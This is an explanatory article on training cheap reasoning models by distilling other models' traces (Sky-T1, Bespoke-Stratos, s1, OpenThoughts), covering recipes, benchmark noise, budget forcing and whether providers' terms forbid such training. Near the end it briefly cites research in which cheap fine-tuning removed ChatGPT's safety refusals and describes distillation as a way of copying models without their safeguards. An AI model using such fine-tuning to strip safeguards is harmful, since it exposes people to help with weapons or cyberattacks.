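# Cheap reasoning models trained on other models' reasoning: s1, Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts

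## How the models were made

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before giving a final answer. OpenAI made the type popular in September 2024 with o1-preview, an early version of its model o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to produce more of the kinds of output that earned a reward. Accuracy rose with the amount of this training and with the time o1 spent on each problem. OpenAI did not publish the method in any detail, and other groups set out to reproduce the result.

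Between January and June 2025, several academic and open-source teams trained reasoning models cheaply. They collected written-out reasoning from a model that already had the skill, and trained an ordinary open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) to produce similar text. NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, a blog post by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, came first, in early January. It introduced a 32-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as o1-preview on math and coding tests, and it put the cost of renting chips for the training run at under $450. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) overstated the result by placing Sky-T1 ahead of o1, when the Berkeley group had compared it only with the weaker o1-preview.

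Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and by January 22 Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* had reported rerunning the Berkeley recipe with R1 as the source of the reasoning. On January 31, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described a model trained on only 1,000 examples. Six days later SiliconANGLE covered it under the headline *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025). In June, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) presented work on public training data by a much larger collaboration that included Muennighoff.

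### Teachers, students and traces

The general technique is distillation: training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Here the outputs are reasoning traces, meaning the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, together with the answer itself. The student learns from them by supervised fine-tuning. It starts out as a finished model. At every position in an example, the training program computes how probable the student makes the token (a word or piece of a word) that the teacher actually wrote next, and then adjusts the student's parameters to raise that probability. With x for the question and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the trace and answer, training minimizes

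L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the student's parameters. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. The student imitates text, and any check on correctness has to happen earlier, when the team picks its examples.

Training on answers alone would teach a model much less than training on reasoning traces. Every answer in AIME, a US school mathematics competition, is a whole number of at most three digits, so a question paired with its answer gives the model only a few tokens to learn from and doesn't show how anyone reached the answer. A trace provides thousands of tokens. The math examples that DeepSeek used to train its own student models averaged about 6,100 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its R1 model. Traces also contain checks, false starts and changes of plan, which models without this training seldom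 produce.

The method therefore needs a teacher whose traces are visible. OpenAI hid o1's traces and showed users only a model-written summary. Its reasons included the user experience, being able to monitor the unaltered reasoning, and "competitive advantage". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the last phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning work it had paid for.

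Other companies soon released models that did show their reasoning. Willison (2024) noted in *QwQ* on November 27 that Alibaba's Qwen team had published QwQ-32B-Preview under an open license. Google followed in December with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Maginative's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* contrasted its fully visible reasoning with o1's. DeepSeek went further with R1, whose license expressly allows people to train new models on its outputs, as DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* pointed out.

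Google's *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* advertised a model that "shows its thought process", but by March 2025 the API, which programs use to query the model, did not return thoughts, according to Google's developer documentation. Only users of the company's AI Studio site could see them. The s1 team had collected its traces through the API before then.

Four tests recur in the results. Scores are the percentage of problems solved, usually at the first attempt.

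- AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are two editions of the school competition, with 30 problems each.
- MATH500 consists of 500 competition math problems of varying difficulty.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the field scored 69.7.
- LiveCodeBench draws programming problems from contest websites, in easy, medium and hard tiers, and its maintainers update it often.

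AIME scores need careful interpretation. One problem is worth 3.3 points, and Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, the documentation of a later student model, warns that scores on so small a test vary widely between repeated runs. Teams also report different baseline scores for the same model. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the student in most of the recipes below, NovaSky reports 16.7 on AIME 2024 and Muennighoff and colleagues report 26.7, a difference of three problems.

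### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos

The Sky-T1 team chose QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher and used questions whose answers it could check automatically. About 10,000 of the final examples are math problems from NuminaMATH, a large public collection, and about 5,000 are programming problems from the APPS and TACO datasets. The team added roughly 1,000 science and puzzle examples from STILL-2, an earlier attempt to reproduce o1.

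GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote QwQ's traces into a uniform layout to make the answers easier to check. QwQ sometimes put its program at the end of a response and sometimes in the middle, and a checker that read only the last block of code marked about 25 percent of its APPS solutions correct. NovaSky reports that the figure passed 90 percent after the rewriting, because most of the apparent errors had been failures to locate the answer.

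The team then used rejection sampling, discarding teacher traces whose final answer failed a check. Math answers had to match the known solution exactly. Code had to pass the datasets' unit tests, which are small automatic checks with known correct results. This left about 17,000 examples in total.

The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is an open-weight model from Alibaba that does not reason at length by itself. The team trained it on the data for three epochs, or full passes, updating the parameters after every 96 examples. Training took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-center chips. The model's score rose from 16.7 to 43.3 on AIME 2024 and from 40.8 to 56.8 on the medium tier of LiveCodeBench. QwQ, the teacher, scored 50.0 and 56.3. The claim that Sky-T1 matches o1-preview holds for math and code but not for GPQA Diamond, where Sky-T1 scored 56.8 and o1-preview 75.2, perhaps because the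 training data contained so little science.

The post also describes how changing the mix of subjects affected the results. The team's first version used only 3,000 to 4,000 math problems, which raised the AIME 2024 score to 43.3%. When the team added programming traces from APPS, the score fell to 36.7%. NovaSky suggests that the two subjects call for different reasoning, since programming traces simulate test inputs and step through code, while math traces tend to be more direct. The team then added harder math problems from NuminaMATH and harder programming problems from TACO. The AIME score returned to 43.3% and the coding results improved. The advice to balance the mix is sensible, but a drop from 13 correct answers to 11 is weak evidence for a theory about how math and programming interfere with each other.

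Smaller student models improved only a little. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the APPS data raised its LiveCodeBench score from 42.6 to 46.3, and the team found that student models with fewer than 32 billion parameters often produced repetitive text.

Bespoke Labs ran Sky-T1's pipeline with three changes. It replaced QwQ with DeepSeek-R1. It dropped the rewriting step, because R1's traces were already orderly enough to parse and train on. It also replaced the parsing rules that decided which math solutions were correct with GPT-4o-mini. Those rules used pattern matching and symbolic algebra and often failed to extract a right answer, so the filter discarded good solutions along with bad ones. Switching to GPT-4o-mini raised the share of solutions retained from 25 percent to 73 percent. Generating the whole dataset took an hour and a half.

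According to Bespoke Labs' model card, *Bespoke-Stratos-32B*, the model was trained with the same settings as Sky-T1, including the batch size of 96, though the run took 27 hours on eight H100s. It scored 63.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3 for Sky-T1. It also beat Sky-T1 by 93.0 to 82.4 on MATH500 and by 71.1 to 57.9 on LiveCodeBench overall, but only by 58.1 to 56.8 on GPQA Diamond. The AIME gain amounts to six problems and comes with large gains on two bigger tests, so it is unlikely to be noise. The cause is less clear, because Bespoke-Stratos used both a better teacher and a better filter.

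A 7-billion-parameter version improved at mathematics, contrary to the Berkeley team's experience. Its score rose from 10.0 to 20.0 on AIME 2024 and from 74.2 to 82.0 on MATH500, gains that Bespoke Labs tentatively attributes to the quality of the data. Its score on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench fell from 3.3 to 1.6.

### s1 and budget forcing

The s1 team, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, focused on choosing questions. It began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMATH, and the rest included science olympiad problems, law school entrance test questions and crosswords. The team also compiled two small sets of its own, one of 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability and one of 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in interviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated a reasoning trace and an answer for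 every question. To keep evaluation problems out of the training data, the team removed questions that shared runs of eight words or symbols with them.

The team then filtered the questions for quality, difficulty and diversity. For quality, it removed questions on which the API had returned an error, which left 54,116, and then badly formatted ones, such as questions that referred to missing images, which left 51,581. For difficulty, it had two ordinary Qwen models attempt every remaining question. One had 7 billion parameters, and the other, with 32 billion, was the model the team would later train. Dropping every question that either model could solve left 24,496.

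For diversity, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions by subject, using the American Mathematical Society's classification. A program then picked a subject at random, with equal chances for each, and drew one question from it. The draw favored questions with longer Gemini traces, because the team reasoned that harder problems need longer traces. The program ranked the subject's questions by trace length and halved the weight at each rank, so the question with the longest trace had about a one in two chance of selection, the next about one in four, and so on. The team had already included 384 examples from sources it trusted, and the program repeated the draw until the set reached 1,000 questions across some 50 subjects.

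Unlike the Sky-T1 and Bespoke teams, Muennighoff and colleagues kept solutions with wrong answers, because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. Their automatic grader marked only 53.6 percent of the final 1,000 solutions correct. The good results suggest that a model can learn something useful even from a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples for five epochs in batches of 16, which made 315 updates, and computed the loss on the trace and the answer but not on the question. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The maximum length of the training examples mattered a good deal. When the team cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74 percent of them lost their endings, so the student trained on few complete examples. It used about 20,700 tokens per AIME problem and scored 30.0. When the team left the examples whole,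 the student used about 7,000 tokens per problem and scored 50.0.

A week after the release, the team trained s1.1 on the same 1,000 questions using the same procedure, but with new traces from DeepSeek-R1. Because only the traces changed, s1.1 shows the teacher's influence more clearly than Bespoke-Stratos does. Scores rose from 50.0 to 56.7 on AIME 2024, from 56.6 to 60.6 on GPQA Diamond, and from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME 2025, a gain of seven problems on that last test. The team also tried traces from Claude 3.7, which produced a weaker student than R1's did.

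The second half of the s1 paper describes budget forcing, a method for controlling how long the finished model reasons. The model writes a marker where its reasoning trace ends and its answer begins. Budget forcing controls this marker while the model is running, without changing the model's parameters. To cut reasoning short, a program inserts the marker itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers based on its reasoning so far. To prolong reasoning, the program blocks the marker and adds "Wait" to the trace, and the model continues from there.

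The paper's example is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter, skipped one of the two r's near the end, and arrived at two. It would have stopped there, but the program blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted "Wait". The model then went back to the question, spelled the word out again, counted three r's and gave that as its answer. "Wait" gave the model no new information about the question, but a language model continues whatever text comes before it, and in reasoning traces the word commonly introduces a second look. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a related pattern in a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The word was almost absent early in training and became frequent late in training, in passages where the model revised its work.

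Having the program add "Wait" improved measured scores modestly. On AIME 2024, s1 scored 50.0% with no additions, 53.3% with two and 56.7% with four, a gain of two problems in all. The score had levelled off by six additions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. With s1.1, one or two additions changed neither AIME score, though GPQA Diamond rose from 60.6% to 63.6%.

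Longer reasoning is not always more accurate. In another experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues drew fresh attempts, without intervening in the reasoning, until one came in under a set length limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that the short attempts were on the right track from the start, while the long ones had gone wrong and were backtracking. Budget forcing controls length more reliably than a limit stated in the prompt, because it enforces the limit by design, while the prompted limit held in only 40% of runs.

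### DeepSeek's own students

DeepSeek had used the same basic method on a far larger scale to train six students that it released alongside R1. The training set held 804,745 examples. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 of them, the reasoning examples, by rejection sampling, drawing several responses to each prompt from an intermediate version of R1 and keeping only the correct ones. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The students were existing models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen family and from Llama, Meta's open-weight family. Each went through the data two or three times.

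DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning to train its distilled models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, therefore classes these models as a transfer of R1's outputs rather than as reinforcement learning on small models. *DeepSeek-R1* says that a further round of reinforcement learning could have raised their scores substantially, but that the company left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

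The table compares the 32-billion-parameter student with the cheaper ones. That student started from the base Qwen2.5-32B, before Alibaba's instruction training, while the other teams started from the Instruct version. Each model's developers reported its scores.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Training run | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 19 hours, 8 H100s | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
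| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 27 hours, 8 H100s | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| s1-32B, without budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26 minutes, 16 H100s | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1, without budget forcing | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | same procedure as s1 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (intermediate version) | 800,000 | not stated | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

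In Bespoke Labs' own tests, DeepSeek's student model scored 66.7 on AIME 2024, only one problem ahead of Bespoke-Stratos. DeepSeek's large dataset made a clearer difference for smaller models. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 43.3 in the company's tests, against 20.0 for Bespoke-Stratos-7B.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, describes improving smaller models as one use of R1's reasoning. DeepSeek had also tried applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model. After more than 10,000 steps of this training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 for the distilled model of the same size. The distilled model also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is the more economical way to make a small model reason well,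 but that progress beyond the existing level may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

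## Whether a thousand examples are enough

The s1 team trained on 1,000 examples, the Berkeley group on 17,000 and DeepSeek on 800,000, yet all three produced 32-billion-parameter students that reason at length and do well at competition mathematics. One explanation is that the student could already reason and a few traces were enough to bring the ability out, in which case extra examples should add little. If the student instead learns the ability from the traces, its scores should keep rising as the data grows.

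### The case for activation

Muennighoff and colleagues think the model gained its reasoning ability during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text, including a great deal of worked reasoning. They suggest that their own 26 minutes of training "just activates" this ability. They liken this to LIMA, a 2023 study in which 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow users' preferences. Zitong Yang, who started the s1 project with Muennighoff, also discusses sample-efficient reasoning in a doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), under the heading "pretraining as the foundation of capability".

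Much of the evidence that a thousand examples can be enough comes from s1, which trained the same student model on different selections from a pool of 59,000 questions. Training on the chosen 1,000 gave a score of 50.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7 for a random 1,000 and 26.7 for 1,000 spread evenly across subjects without regard to difficulty. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, one problem more than the chosen 1,000, but took 394 chip-hours instead of seven. Only about half of the chosen reasoning traces were correct, which would make them poor material for learning mathematics, but they may be good enough for learning to work at length and check each step.

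MATH500 is a much larger test than AIME, and its scores suggest that activating ability the student already had matters more than selecting examples carefully. The student scored 84.0 before training, 90.6 after training on 1,000 random examples and 93.0 after training on the chosen 1,000. A random thousand of Gemini's traces produced almost three quarters of the gain.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, turned the idea into an explicit hypothesis that the number of examples a model needs depends on how completely pretraining has covered the subject and how well the examples show the model how to use what it knows, rather than on how hard the task is. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the student that s1 and Sky-T1 used, on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1 on AIME 2024 and 94.8 on MATH500. Its score on problems from a Chinese high school competition rose from 27.3 to 75.4, although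 the training set contained no Chinese.

Their most telling experiment trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. This model has the same size and architecture as the newer one, but its pretraining data was weaker, especially in mathematics and code. After training, it scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH500. Because both models trained on the same examples, most of the 47-point gap on AIME must come from what each had already learned.

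Ye and colleagues also claim that training on their 817 examples works better than training on 114,000 from the OpenThoughts project, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they trained the same student model on the larger set, it scored 50.2 on AIME 2024, 80.6 on MATH500 and 80.5 on AMC23, a 40-problem school competition. Those scores average 70.4, against 81.3 for LIMO. The OpenThoughts team trained its own 32-billion-parameter model on the 114,000 examples and reports an average of 83.7 on the same three tests. LIMO's lead may therefore come more from training settings or grading than from the data.

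These small sets took a lot of preparation. The LIMO team started with tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models, including R1, to find the ones those models often got wrong. The s1 team collected Gemini's reasoning on all 59,000 questions before choosing 1,000.

### What more data bought

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025), the OpenThoughts paper, reports that scores kept rising well past a thousand examples. The project began with the 17,000 examples of Bespoke-Stratos. OpenThoughts-114K added more questions of the same kinds, with traces from R1, and dropped math and code traces that failed a check. OpenThoughts2-1M added new sources, including questions written by language models. OpenThoughts3-1.2M has 850,000 math examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the AIME 2025 score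 rose from 12.7 for Bespoke-Stratos-7B to 25.3 with OpenThoughts-114K, 38.7 with OpenThoughts2-1M and 53.3 with OpenThoughts3-1.2M, the training set for OpenThinker3-7B.

Each new dataset differed from the last in more than size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Training the same student on 100,000 examples drawn from the final set gives a cleaner comparison. Averaged over ten test runs, the student scored 41.0 on AIME 2025 with those examples and 53.3 with the full 1.2 million. Twelve times as much data from the same recipe added about 12 points.

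The team arrived at the recipe through more than 1,000 controlled experiments. It divided the work into six steps: finding sources of questions, mixing them, filtering the questions, removing duplicates and deciding how many answers to collect for each question, filtering the answers, and choosing the teacher. It varied one step at a time, usually fixing the best option before going on to the next. To test each option, it built a set of 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the scores on eight tests of math, code and science. That size, the midpoint between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, was large enough to show differences between options and small enough to keep the experiments affordable. The team held back four further tests, including AIME 2025, until the end so that it could not tune the recipe to them. It could still have missed an option that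 lost early but would have won in combination with a later choice.

Several results went against common practice. Mixing questions from many sources made the student model worse. For code, the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, while a blend of sixteen gave 36.4. Filtering answers for correctness did not help either. In math, keeping only answers that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0, while a random sample of the same size gave 41.6. Collecting sixteen answers per question instead of one made little difference at a fixed dataset size, but it let the team expand the dataset by getting sixteen examples from each good question. At that rate, the final 1.2 million examples come from about 75,000 questions.

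The biggest surprise was that QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model that taught Sky-T1, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1. Its students scored 1.9 points higher on average when it supplied the code traces and 2.6 points higher when it supplied the math traces. Yet R1 itself outscores QwQ-32B on several of the tests, including by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. A model's test scores are evidently a poor guide to how well it teaches. In another example, a student trained on Claude 3.7's traces for s1's 1,000 questions scored 40.0 on AIME 2024, while one trained on R1's traces scored 56.7.

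The s1 and OpenThoughts teams both found that hard questions, or questions that draw long responses, make better training material than random ones. They also agree that wrong answers do little harm. They disagree about variety, since s1 drew on about 50 subjects and OpenThoughts did best with one or two sources per field. Even so, s1's worst result came from the set that maximized variety and ignored difficulty. They disagree most about quantity. The s1 team saw almost no benefit from using 59,000 examples, but that was its whole unselected pool, whereas the OpenThoughts team filtered its questions before scaling up.

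Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos depended on rejection sampling. The OpenThoughts experiments suggest this was unnecessary, but the effect of filtering depends on the size of the student. When Guha and colleagues trained students on the 114,000-example set with and without verification, the 7-billion-parameter student scored higher with unverified data (45.0 versus 41.9), while the 32-billion-parameter student scored higher with verified data (64.5 versus 62.1). The Berkeley group may therefore have been right to filter the data for the model it was training.

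In another experiment, the OpenThoughts team removed the self-reflection from 12,000 examples, using words such as "wait" to find it. The average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to about 330, and the student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. Keeping the reflection but discarding every trace longer than 8,192 tokens lowered the average less, to 42.3. These results fit the activation hypothesis, under which a student needs to see long traces full of checking. Because such traces are long, the number of examples understates how much text the student trains on. s1's 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens.

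### How much the scores can show

A skeptic can object that many of these differences are too small to mean anything. If p is the share of AIME's 30 problems that a model solves, and those problems are a sample of the kind it might meet, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / 30)

which comes to 9.1 points when p is one half. A score of 50 is then compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 32 to 68. Giving two models the same 30 problems makes the comparison between them somewhat more precise, but not by enough to settle the question of quantity. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of using all 59,000 examples in place of the chosen 1,000. On AIME 2024 it runs from 13.3 points worse to 20.0 points better. Their experiment is therefore compatible with the kind of gain that OpenThoughts later reported.

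The evidence for budget forcing is even weaker. It gained only two problems on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, adding "Wait" four times raised s1's score from 26.7 to 36.7, a gain of three problems. Five more problems out of 60, with gains on both tests, is encouraging but not conclusive, and the MATH500 score fell from 92.6 to 92.2 under the same treatment. The preference for "Wait" over "Hmm" is based on a single AIME problem, although "Wait" did better on all three tests than extending the reasoning without adding a word. All these figures come from the team that invented the method.

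The s1 abstract also states that the model exceeds o1-preview on competition math "by up to 27%". This is a relative gain, from o1-preview's 44.6 on AIME 2024 to s1's 56.7. The difference is 12.1 points, or between three and four problems. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview was still well ahead, by 73.3 to 59.6.

Replacing the traces had a larger effect. The model retrained on R1's traces, s1.1, solved seven more problems on AIME 2025. That gain is roughly twice the standard error for a difference between two such scores, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Budget forcing added nothing further on AIME, perhaps because the student had already learned to recheck its work from R1's traces. Guha and colleagues list an AIME 2025 score of 60.0 for what appears to be the same model, while the s1 paper reports 50.0. The model's other three scores are the same in both papers.

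Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this instability by running nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices among likely words. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC23. Moving a model to different hardware shifted its AIME score by as much as 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

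The s1 team avoided random sampling by always choosing the most probable token, but the model's scores still changed between runs. Tiny numerical differences could change one token after thousands of identical ones, and the rest of the trace would then differ.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, running each AIME test ten times and each larger test three times. Many gains that other teams had credited to reinforcement learning disappeared, but the gains from training on traces remained. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training on four of the datasets. OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad problems.

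| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 38.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 | 48.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 | 55.6 |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | 1,000,000 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 | 46.9 |

A thousand examples clearly helped this student, and 17,000 helped about as much on AIME. But the million-example set raised the AIME 2025 score by 34 points, against 14 for s1.1, a difference too large to be noise. In the last row, the student improved greatly on AIME but fell behind OpenThoughts-114K on the two larger tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the data suited the tests its makers were watching. Grading could also be involved. In one of the OpenThoughts team's own checks, changing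 the software that extracts the final answer moved one model's MATH500 score from 55.0 to 82.2.

The same audit offers a test of what activation means. If training only made a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, its lead over the original model should shrink when both get several attempts at each problem. Instead, on AIME 2024, the s1.1 student's lead grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. Training on the traces evidently let the student solve some problems that the original model did not solve in ten tries. A looser version of the activation hypothesis could still hold, in which the model already had the knowledge but had never worked long enough to use it.

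### The size and origin of the student

Much of the conflict between s1 and OpenThoughts may come from the size of the student models. The OpenThoughts experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, while s1 and LIMO used models with 32 billion, where the benefit of huge datasets is hard to see. Muennighoff and colleagues list 50.0 on AIME 2025 for s1.1 and 49.6 for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. The two are also level on MATH500, and DeepSeek's model leads by only 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's model also leads on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek reported a score of 72.6 and a later comparison in the s1 paper gave 58.3, so its lead over s1.1's 56.7 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 15.9 points. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a million examples, beat DeepSeek's student by 6 points on AIME 2025, or about two problems.

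This pattern fits the LIMO hypothesis fairly well. A larger model retains more from pretraining and needs less prompting to use it, while a smaller one has more to learn from the traces. The older Qwen model's failure also fits, as does an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the few on a student from outside the Qwen family. Guha and colleagues trained it on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 0.3 to 30.3. The same data raised the score of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model from 8.0 to 41.0. Large datasets can evidently teach a model that initially solves almost none of these problems. LIMO's result with the older Qwen model gives reason to doubt that 1,000 examples could do the same for Llama.

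Very small students have trouble even with plentiful data. The Berkeley group had seen repetitive output from models below 32 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, describes a more serious case, in which ordinary supervised fine-tuning on traces left the 3-billion-parameter version brittle and wordy, and some of its outputs never ended. The developers turned to logit distillation, which trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, rather than only the token the teacher wrote. This made the model less wordy and made later reinforcement learning more stable. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, which a collection of written traces does not include.

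Later work has tended to favor small datasets. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often sufficient, that their structure and quality matter more than their number, and that adding data can even lower performance. The retests confirm that a thousand examples are enough to make a capable model reason at length, but a 7-billion-parameter student needed more to reach its best results.

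A decisive experiment would train student models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, from Qwen and at least one other family, on nested sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million examples. All the questions would come from one pool and all the traces from one teacher, and each size would have both a curated and a random selection. Every combination would need several training runs, with the number of training steps tuned separately for each dataset size. The test would also need many more problems than AIME has. If two models each solve about half the problems and their results are independent, it takes around 800 problems for a 5-point difference to reach twice its standard error.

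If activation explains the s1 result, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student's scores should level off soon after 1,000 examples, while the smaller student's scores keep rising. Guha and colleagues have already measured the smaller student's scores with training sets from a few hundred examples to more than a million, and on most of their tests the scores were still rising at the largest size.

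## Whether the teacher's owner may forbid it

Access to a teacher usually comes with a contract, and many of these contracts forbid customers from building competing models. Of the four projects, only s1 took its reasoning traces from a model whose owner imposed such a ban. Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts used open-weight teachers from Alibaba and DeepSeek, although all three also used OpenAI models for other tasks.

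### Whose outputs the projects used

The s1 team collected its Gemini traces through Google's API between December 2024 and the end of January 2025. Google's current *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) include the sentence "You may not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services." The same sentence appeared in the terms of May 2, 2024 and May 20, 2025, so the ban almost certainly applied when the team collected its data.

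Whether s1 broke the rule depends on what "compete" means. One could argue that a university project that gives away its model, data and code does not compete with a commercial service. But anyone can download s1 and run it instead of paying Google, and the ban covers developing a model whatever the developer intends to do with it, with no exception for research.

R1's license, by contrast, permits such training, so Bespoke Labs had the owner's permission. The s1 team also had permission when it made s1.1 from R1's traces, although it had selected the questions partly by the length of Gemini's traces.

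Sky-T1 is a less obvious case because its reasoning came from Alibaba's QwQ, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only reformatted it before training. The student still learned to predict text that an OpenAI model had produced. OpenAI's terms of use also barred customers from using its output to develop competing models, and a ban on using "output" covers reformatted reasoning as well as new reasoning.

| Model or dataset | Source of the traces | Owner's position | Closed models used for other tasks |
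|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Open license | GPT-4o-mini rewrote the traces |
| Bespoke-Stratos | DeepSeek-R1 | Training expressly allowed | GPT-4o-mini judged math solutions |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No competing models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted questions by subject |
| s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Training expressly allowed | Same questions as s1 |
| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | Open license | A GPT model checked math answers in some experiments |

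The judging and sorting added no OpenAI or Anthropic text to the traces, but they helped develop a model. At least one owner objects to such uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of illicitly copying Claude's abilities, and it lists grading tasks as well as reasoning among the things DeepSeek sought.

### The owners' case

Customers accept the terms before they receive any output, and those who object to the terms can choose another teacher. By January 2025 they had a real alternative, at least for reasoning traces.

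Owners also object when rivals benefit from research without paying for it. An API customer pays for running the model, which costs far less than developing it. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), Pat Harrigan, a Republican member of Congress, says that foreign companies could stay six to twelve months behind the United States for "5 to 10% of the spend". This is a politician's estimate, but it is plausible that a company has less reason to pay for a discovery if its competitors can get most of the benefit at a tenth of the price.

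Another argument for forbidding such training is safety. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and argues that a student trained on Claude's outputs is unlikely to keep those safeguards. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, nobody can withdraw the model. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI made the same argument in November 2026, when it also asked Congress to legislate.

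This argument is less persuasive for s1, whose traces mostly concern mathematics and science questions and whose student already had whatever safeguards Alibaba had given it. Fine-tuning can weaken such safeguards even by accident. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites research in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning, through OpenAI's own service, removed ChatGPT's safeguards. But fine-tuning on an open-weight teacher's traces carries the same risk, so a ban on using Gemini's output does nothing to reduce it. Anthropic's concern is more persuasive where the traces themselves teach a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems.

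### The case against a ban

Opponents of these bans point out that distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic itself calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", but its example is of leading companies routinely distilling their own models into cheaper versions. Anthropic does not thereby concede that a rival may distill those models.

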